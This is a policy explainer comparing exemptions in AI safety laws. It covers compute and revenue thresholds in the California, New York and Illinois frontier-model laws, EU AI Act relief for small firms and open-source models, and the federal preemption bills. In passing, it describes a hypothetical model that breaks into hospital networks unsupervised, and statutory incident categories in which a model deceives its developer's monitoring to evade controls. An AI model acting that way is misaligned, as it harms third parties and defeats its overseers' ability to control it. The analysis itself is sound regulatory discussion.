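# Exemptions in AI safety laws: whom they protect and where the duties go

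## What AI safety laws require and what an exemption changes

AI safety laws require companies to look for dangers in the AI systems they build or use, reduce those dangers, and report on them to the public or a regulator. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and three US states have since passed narrower laws aimed at the most powerful models. None of these laws applies to everyone who works with AI. An exemption, or carve-out, is any rule that frees a party, a model or a use from all or part of a duty. This includes thresholds that leave small companies out of scope, even if the law doesn't call them exemptions.

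An exemption saves the exempt party time and money by releasing it from safety work it would otherwise have done. The text of the exemption often doesn't indicate who, if anyone, should do that work instead.

### A lab, a start-up and a hospital

AI products usually pass through several hands. Suppose that a company called Alder trains a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce code. Alder is the developer. It publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, so that anyone can download and run the model. That makes it an open-weight model. (It is open-source only if the licence and the published information also meet certain conditions.)

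Brook, a start-up with fifteen employees, downloads the model, retrains it on hospital records and sells the result as a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Brook is a downstream modifier because it altered someone else's model. Carrow, a hospital that buys and uses the tool, is the deployer. The tool puts a patient with chest pain too far down the queue. The patient is the affected person, who has no contract with Alder or Brook and has probably never heard of either.

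In EU law, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Alder is therefore the provider of the model and Brook the provider of the triage tool. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that sell into the Union, wherever they are based.

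In a second, larger hypothetical accident, Brook's version of the model, running without supervision, breaks into other hospitals' networks and does more than $1 billion of damage. The three US state laws focus on events of this size. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The harm to the patient with chest pain falls outside that definition, regardless of the companies' size. No exemption is involved, because those laws never imposed a duty covering such an accident. The EU Act covers both accidents.

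### The main duties

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules for advanced AI, among them state bills, part of the EU regime and voluntary industry commitments. All nine expect developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. With the other duties that recur in the statutes, the list looks like this:

- Publish a safety framework: the developer sets out how it finds and handles severe risks, posts the document on its website and then has to follow it.
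- Assess and reduce risk: the developer checks what dangerous things a model can do and applies safeguards to match.
- Report incidents: the developer notifies the state of serious events, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and alerts an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- Secure the weights: the developer protects unreleased models against theft and tampering.
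- Submit to audit: an independent outsider checks every year whether the developer has complied.

The three state laws require a large developer to write a framework describing its own approach to ten topics, including risk assessment, weight security and incident response. The developer faces a penalty if it departs from what it wrote, but the laws do not prescribe any test or level of safety. Most of the other duties depend on the framework, so a company exempt from writing one is exempt from those too.

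Audits are the least settled requirement. According to CSIS, an audit duty was added to California's bill in July 2025 but dropped from the final text, and New York's legislators removed a similar duty from their bill after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the United States.

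### The laws and their dates

| Law | In force in December 2026 | Still to come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Bans on certain practices; duties for general-purpose AI models | Duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers' duties, since 1 January 2026 | First annual state reports, 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing yet | Whole act, 1 January 2027 |
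| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing yet | Act, 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits, 1 January 2028 |

The EU Act is the broadest of the four and sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models and high-risk systems. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes of the models that took the most computation to train. A high-risk system is one for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or one that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. Emergency triage is on the list, so Brook's tool would be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The law firm Cooley notes that it did not change the schedule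 for general-purpose models, including the EU AI Office's power to enforce those duties from August 2026.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to both Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Latham & Watkins, so it has applied to developers there for eleven months. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, has no general start date. The date that recurs in it, 1 January 2027, is a deadline for reports by state bodies.

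New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final version closely follows California's law. Illinois was next to enact a law. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* dates the signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins dates it to 7 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the requirements for frameworks and audits but not those for transparency and incident reports, which start when the act takes effect.

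All three state laws could be short-lived. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws and create a duty of care for AI firms.

### The legal forms of an exemption

Some exemptions are written into definitions, where they are easy to overlook. In California and New York, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, but sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Illinois also excludes sharing mainly for research. If Alder gives an unreleased model to an outside testing group, it has not deployed the model and does not have to produce a transparency report.

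A threshold is a scope definition that includes a number. The state laws use two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Unlike other exemptions, a threshold is something a company can cross simply by growing, and the company can foresee doing so.

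A full exemption releases a named party from every duty in a law. The clearest example is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which does not apply to the research computing consortium Empire AI, or to accredited colleges and universities in the state so far as they are doing academic research on AI models.

A partial exemption removes some duties and keeps others. A frontier developer below the revenue line still has to publish a short transparency report for each new model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit. The transparency report covers seven items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, none of which is an assessment of danger. In all three states, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer therefore faces no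 fine under the act for failing to report an incident, so in practice its legal duty to report comes close to an exemption.

Grandfather clauses exempt products already on the market, for a time or until somebody changes them. If Brook starts selling its triage tool in Europe before the high-risk duties begin, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting them. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. If the tool is for public authorities, as it would be if Carrow were a public hospital, the exemption also ends on a fixed date in 2030.

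### Where a lifted duty can go

When a law exempts a party from a duty, that duty may fall to another party that the law names, to general law, to the state, or to nobody.

The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, divides responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider of a general image tool must build in reasonable and adequate safeguards and respond to misuse, but it does not have to guarantee that no user will ever produce such an image. A deployer that bypasses those safeguards to make the images breaks the law itself, so responsibility for them moves from the provider to the deployer.

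The US state laws leave almost no room for this kind of transfer. CSIS points out that California and New York place obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have extended them to companies that supply computing power. Illinois also involves auditors, but only to check on large developers. If one of these laws releases Alder from its duties, neither Brook nor Carrow takes them on. New York does let a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, but this defence applies only after the harm has occurred and doesn't require the other person to publish or report anything.

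Legislators meant general law to be the fallback. Each of the three state acts has a clause under which its duties add to those in other law and relieve nobody of them. The most important of those other duties is the duty to take reasonable care. Under the law of negligence, a person who fails to do so must compensate anyone injured as a result. Even if Brook is exempt from every AI statute in the country, the patient with chest pain can still sue it.

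Negligence law is a poor substitute for some duties, though. It applies after an injury, and the patient has to find out what went wrong and prove that Brook was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. It does not require Brook to publish a framework or tell a regulator about a near miss. It is more useful to consider each part of an exempted duty separately than to say that the duty "passes to general law", which one could say of almost any exemption because general law nearly always still applies. Negligence law may cover compensation for harm, for example, while no one is required to do the reporting or the testing.

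Sometimes the state takes over part of the work. The original EU Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Commission and the member states must help them, and the Commission must publish practical examples. Carrow still has to act on training its nurses, but less of the work falls to Carrow alone. Government testing in the United States is a less clear example. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. This testing covers some of what a mandatory outside evaluation would have covered in California, but it requires the companies' consent.

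The last possibility is that nobody has the duty. California's legislature says in its findings that the law is meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledges that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Until then, no one has to write a safety framework for those models. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the review itself doesn't impose a duty on anyone. When no one has a duty, the risk stays with the people who use the models or are affected by them. Governor JB Pritzker made a related point when he signed the Illinois act, warning against letting a few actors "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", as the Daily Herald reported.

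### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The text of a statute establishes who is exempt and whether the law assigns their duties to someone else, but not whether anyone carries out those duties. The legislative record shows who asked for an exemption and when it entered the bill. It rarely proves that the request was the reason for the exemption, and a company that lobbied for an exemption may never use it. Legal and technical analyses identify ways a developer could stay outside a law, but they don't establish that any developer has done so. Some of these ways are avoidance, which complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Others are evasion, which breaks the law, and some writers call cases between the two "avoision".

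Studies of other industries measure firms' behaviour. Many look for bunching, an excess of firms just below a regulatory threshold, which is a statistical sign that firms respond to it. AI companies may respond differently because their costs and thresholds are different. Their own conduct is the most direct evidence, but there is little of it so far because one state law is less than a year old and two have not taken effect. Their motives are also hard to determine, since a company that trains a model just under a compute threshold may be avoiding the law or only saving money.

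## Small developers in the statutes: compute and revenue thresholds

A developer can count as small in two ways under the three US state laws. If it trains its models with less computation than the laws' threshold, it has no duties, whatever its revenue. A developer with modest revenue that trains a model above the threshold has a few duties but is exempt from the expensive ones. Some published summaries don't distinguish between these two cases, which leads companies with modest revenue to think that the laws don't apply to them.

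### Two tests in sequence

The first test is a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which applies only to foundation models. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a very large model that only predicts the weather would not count.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold, so some duties start months before it has anything to sell.

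The $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test. A retailer with $50 billion in sales therefore has no duties under any of the three acts if its biggest model took 9 × 10^25 operations. The revenue test counts the previous calendar year's gross revenue, meaning sales before costs, from any line of business, but not money from investors.

New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* therefore advises companies to work out whether they are a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. New York also limits its act to frontier models that companies develop or operate in the state, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

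### Duties above and below $500 million

This is how SB 53 divides its duties:

| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Seven descriptive items | The same items, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
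| No materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and about compliance with its own framework |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation, no gagging contracts, notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Safety framework that it publishes, follows and reviews every year | No | Yes |
| Summaries for the state of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
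| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Illinois divides the transparency report in the same way, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. It adds the yearly audit for large developers. Its penalties are higher, rising to $3 million for a repeated violation, according to Latham & Watkins. New York's final text has no whistleblower protection, MultiState reports, but it requires large developers to pay assessments that fund oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has a separate section on disclosure by large frontier developers.

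Some summaries can leave readers thinking that only large frontier developers have duties under these laws. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as applying to large frontier developers, with over $500 million in revenue. AGORA's short summary of SB 53 likewise assigns transparency reports to large frontier developers, although the statute assigns them to "a frontier developer". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) correctly says that the reporting requirement applies to all frontier developers, "not only those that have over $500 million in annual revenue".

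The mistake would rarely lead to a fine for a smaller developer, because the attorney general can't seek one from it, but it could lead to a lawsuit. Under California's whistleblower rules, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size, and the court can award legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating. Once the employee shows that the protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This makes the ban on retaliation the most enforceable duty that SB 53 places on a smaller developer. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and a lab that isn't required to have a safety framework may have few of them.

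### The same model with three sets of accounts

Alder, the developer in the earlier example, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and pays for the run with investors' money. It had $200 million in revenue last year and has no affiliates.

Alder is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the seven-item transparency report by the day it releases the model. It doesn't have to check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If it does check, it can keep the results private, though it can't make misleading claims about the risk. If the model deceives Alder's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, Alder has 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt, Alder doesn't have to report the theft, because California requires a report only when a theft leads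 to death or bodily injury.

Suppose Alder never releases the model and uses it only for its own research. It hasn't deployed anything, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, and only large developers must send summaries of internal risks. Unless there is an incident, California may never learn that the model exists.

With $600 million in revenue, Alder is a large frontier developer, even if its model has not changed. It must write, publish and follow a framework covering the ten topics, add risk assessments to its transparency report, send the state its summaries on internal use and set up the anonymous channel. It is also subject to penalties. SB 53 has no grace period, so if Alder passes $500 million during 2026, it becomes large on 1 January 2027, perhaps before it has finished its accounts for the year. If its revenue later falls below the threshold, it stops being large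 the following January. Illinois will require the yearly audit from 2028.

In the last version, Alder again has $200 million in revenue, but it has a controlling parent that earns $2 billion from selling furniture. Together they have $2.2 billion, so Alder counts as large and has every duty that it had at $600 million. The parent's revenue counts because it controls Alder, whatever its line of business. An investor with a big stake but no control isn't an affiliate, so its revenue isn't added to the total. This makes corporate structure one possible way around the test.

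### The European Union: capability first, paperwork by size

The EU's strictest duties for AI models apply regardless of revenue. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. Alder's model took twenty times the EU threshold to train, so Alder would have these duties whether its revenue was $200 million or zero.

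The European threshold is also less rigid. Alder must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

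Under the US state laws, Alder can't avoid the duties by arguing that its model is harmless, and California can't extend them to a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without amending its statute.

The EU AI Act lets small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and generally no more than €50 million in turnover, submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. It also caps their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, while larger companies face the higher of the two. The July 2026 amendments extended relief for small firms to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. Under a recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble), small providers of general-purpose models should have simplified ways to comply.

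Brook, with its fifteen employees, can therefore describe its triage tool more briefly once the high-risk duties begin, but it must still manage the tool's risks and meet the accuracy requirements. This relief avoids the main problem with the American revenue test because the safety work stays with the company that built the product.

### How many models the thresholds catch

By one count of published estimates for May 2026, three models were trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the European presumption covered about eighteen models, while the American compute test covered three, from at most three developers. Roughly 30 models are projected to exceed 10^26 by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies will be lower, because some developers will release several such models.

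The May count is seven months old, and it was probably too low even then. Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute. For a standard language model, one method is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six, which gives the approximate number of operations. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. Another method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If a developer publishes none of these inputs, outsiders have to guess or leave the model out, and each omission lowers the count.

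The estimates may undercount frontier developers for two reasons. The formula covers only the main training run, while the statutes also count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Published lists also tend to cover only released models, but a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

Under California's law, a company in effect decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, because developers don't have to register and training compute isn't among the seven items in the transparency report. The legislature seems to have seen the problem, since it requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who meets them.

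### The federal bills

Two related proposals in Congress would change who is exempt. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described its main bargain as federal rules combined with a three-year preemption, during which federal law would override state law. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

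The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 test and replaces the single revenue line with three tiers:

| Tier | Test beyond 10^26 operations | Main duties it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | In the past 36 months, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
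| Very large | In the past 36 months, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier, with a report at least every six months |

A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending conditions. A lab like Alder, with revenue of $200 million a year, is far above the $50 million revenue line, so its status depends on whether it has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, whoever supplied the money. A lab that had spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier.

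Even in that tier, a smaller developer faces more legal risk than it does under the state laws. Any frontier developer that broke the transparency or incident rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend its work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of an incident is also broader than California's, so Alder would have to report the theft of its weights even if nobody was hurt.

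Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The bill directs this official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

### Would smaller developers fall under neither system?

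Smaller developers could end up with no safety duties if federal law bound only large developers and also blocked state laws for everyone else. Both proposals carry this risk, but at different points.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft, unlike the state laws, requires even an ordinary frontier developer to have a minimum gross revenue. A lab above 10^26 operations but below that revenue minimum would have no federal duties as a frontier developer. If the draft also blocked SB 53 for that lab, the lab would no longer owe California transparency or incident reports.

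Whether that would happen depends on how far the preemption reaches, and commentators disagree. *GAAIA and Pre Deployment AI Law Preemption* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats all three state acts as laws on model development, which the draft would override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but considers its preemption "sweeping" and the bill net-negative as written. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that the same preemption is "extremely narrow" and traces the disagreement to a single missing word. For small labs, the breadth of the clause matters less than whether it covers companies that the federal duties leave out.

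The FRONTIER Act mostly solves this problem for labs above 10^26, because its bottom tier has no revenue test, but the mismatch appears below that threshold. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It defines an AI developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless it only deploys one. This definition includes companies far too small to have any duty under the bill.

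The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties in the three areas for these companies, which neither it nor the three state acts bind. California's legislature has already acknowledged that it may need to legislate for models behind the frontier, but in those areas only Congress could act, since the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold. ARI also objects that this preemption, unlike the June draft's, has no end date.

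A second gap affects the biggest developers. ARI points out that the preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for independent verification would take years to build. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal framework, and during that year they could be subject to neither the state duty nor the federal one.

A state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing "new". The sponsors evidently intend the clause to cover such laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and control over their own purchasing. The patient in the triage example could still sue. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and enforce the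 federal duties.

California already has a way to avoid duplicate incident reporting without leaving a gap. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead, but if it breaks that rule, it also breaks state law.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action by 9 September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The article mentions a measure on transparency, incident reports and outside audits, which may be the FRONTIER Act, so a committee may have acted on it by then. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends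 in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard.

### Should a company's size matter?

Supporters of a size exemption argue first that compliance costs weigh more on small companies, because writing a framework, running assessments and paying auditors cost a certain minimum whatever a company earns. If these costs keep new companies out, the largest developers face less competition. Supporters can also point out that very few companies work at the frontier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reported that Obernolte made this case for his own bill, which he said "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced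 models".

The argument is much stronger below 10^26 operations than above it.

A rough calculation shows why. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Alder's run would cost twice that, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A company that can raise $280 million for one training run can probably afford to write a safety framework, even if it has little revenue. For a start-up like Brook, the same framework could take up a large part of the staff's time.

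The case against a size exemption is that danger depends on what a model can do. Alder's model has the same capabilities at $200 million in revenue as at $600 million, and thieves who stole the weights would gain just as much. Legislative findings in California and New York support this view. Both declare that collective safety depends partly on frontier developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", with no reference to revenue. ARI adds that only developers have access to the information that transparency and audit laws call for. If the law exempts the developer, a customer or a regulator can't easily do the work in its place.

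This objection also applies to the compute threshold, though less strongly. Compute is at least related to capability, and a developer can measure it before release. But the relationship shifts as algorithms improve, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. The EU's power to designate smaller models addresses this directly but leaves developers with less certainty.

For now, the compute threshold probably accounts for nearly all of the exemptions. Only a few known models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, so there can't be many developers that meet the compute test but have less than $500 million in revenue. That could change if the number of such models passes 200 by 2030, because more of them would then come from companies with small revenues and rich investors. A spending test like the one in the FRONTIER Act would cover most of these companies, and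 it would cover more if Congress dropped the additional requirement of $50 million in revenue.

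## Open-weight models in the statutes and federal guidelines

An exemption can also depend on how a developer releases its model. The EU AI Act exempts publishers of open-source models from some of the paperwork required of other developers, and White House guidelines from August 2026 exempt open-weight models from government testing before release. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, although some of its duties have little effect once other people have copied a model.

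### Open-source systems in the EU Act

The Act has separate exemptions for AI systems and for general-purpose models. Alder's weights are a model, while Brook's triage tool, with its screens, settings and connection to the hospital's records, is a system.

Article 2(12) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5, or fall under Article 50, whose transparency rules cover chatbots and AI-generated media. If Brook gave away its triage tool, including the code and weights, Brook would still have every duty of a high-risk provider. Charging nothing would not remove those duties either, because the Act treats free supply in the course of a commercial activity as supply to the market.

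Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls this exception "surprisingly limited". In practice, an open-source licence relieves a provider of even less than that suggests, because providers of closed systems outside those three groups have hardly any duties under the Act apart from the one on AI literacy.

Because Article 5 still applies, the ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent also covers open-source image generators. The European Union adapted the ban to them in the preamble to its July 2026 amendments. Before release, the publisher needs safeguards that withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". After release, it has to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable for its release strategy, and the preamble gives open-source releases as an example. Unlike a company that runs its generator on a website,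 a publisher of weights can't block abusive users. It can issue a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

### Which duties the exemption for models lifts

Article 53(2) contains the exemption for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page has the amended text. Article 54(6) adds a smaller exemption for providers outside the Union.

| Duty of a general-purpose model's provider | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
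| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for the authorities, including the training process and test results | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| A representative in the Union, if the provider is outside it | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities | Yes | Yes |
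| Risk evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No (closed models of this kind are free of it too) | Yes |

The European Commission explains the open-source exemption and its limits in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Open-source models can contribute to research and growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already made the model fairly transparent. But weights don't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

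The exemption does not apply at all to models with systemic risk. Alder's model is far above the 10^25 threshold, so an open-source licence would not remove any of its duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the usual lower limit for general-purpose models at 10^23 operations, so the exemption matters mainly for models between 10^23 and 10^25. Suppose Alder also publishes a smaller model, Alder Mini, which took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and so falls within this range.

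Alder doesn't have to prepare a technical file on Alder Mini, and nobody else has to prepare one in its place. The Commission can still request information and evaluate the model itself, but this is a weaker substitute because it happens only if the Commission chooses to do it.

### The conditions for calling a model open source

To qualify for the exemption, Alder has to meet the guidelines' conditions on licensing, monetisation and published information. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

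The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the exemption is lost. The European Commission (2025) gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- permission for research or non-commercial use only
- a ban on passing the model on
- an extra licence for companies above a certain number of monthly users
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

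Alder may require users to credit it or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. It could probably prohibit users from developing biological weapons, but not from competing with its own products. Alder can also verify users' identities before they download the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

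The condition on money covers more than the price of the download. Alder loses the exemption if people can reach the model only through its own website and must pay or view paid advertisements there. It also loses the exemption if users must buy support, or if it collects their personal data for anything other than security. Optional extras are allowed, so Alder can give away Alder Mini and sell a premium version with more features. A company of any size can therefore use the exemption as part of a profitable business.

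Finally, Alder must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what another company needs to build it into a product. Alder doesn't have to publish its training data. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls this a minimalist definition because it doesn't guarantee that anyone else could reproduce the model. Some developers call their models open even though they don't meet these conditions, as a later section explains.

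### SB 53 after the download

SB 53 applies the same rules to open and closed developers. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so Alder would owe a transparency report for its large model whether it sold access or gave the weights away. Large developers must also have a safety framework that explains how they secure "unreleased" weights, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so that requirement no longer applies to a model once its developer publishes the weights.

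The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form. In the text that AGORA reproduces, however, this applies only if the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion for its model's answers about nerve agents just because an open model gives the same answers.

Of the developer's duties, incident reporting works worst after the weights are released. Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of weights that leads to injury can hardly happen, because Alder has made them public. Deception counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and Alder has no controls on Carrow's servers. Catastrophic harm and a deadly loss of control can still occur, but on computers that Alder can't monitor.

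In the earlier accident, Brook's version of the model breaks into other hospitals' networks. If Brook had rented access through Alder's servers, Alder might have noticed the activity in its logs and cut Brook off. Because Brook downloaded the weights, Alder may first learn of the attack from the news. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* provides for a reporting mechanism for members of the public, so Carrow could report the attack, but the act doesn't require it to.

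Responding to the accident is even harder, because Alder could publish a warning or a corrected model but couldn't switch off the copies. A California State Assembly committee recognized part of this problem when it amended an earlier version of the bill to make developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The final law requires a transparency report, but the report doesn't have to include that disclosure.

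The law still doesn't require the impossible, because large developers write their own frameworks. An open-weight publisher can leave out any promise to monitor users, so it can't be penalized for breaking one, and nobody else takes over the monitoring.

### The White House framework of August 2026

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that called for a framework under which the government would test advanced models before release. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and exempts open-weight models from US companies. The people who described the framework to the Journal expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic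 and Google, but possibly not Meta or SpaceX.

There is no published official text to check this against. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to release one. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a policy analyst filed a freedom-of-information request for it. Everything known about the exemption comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

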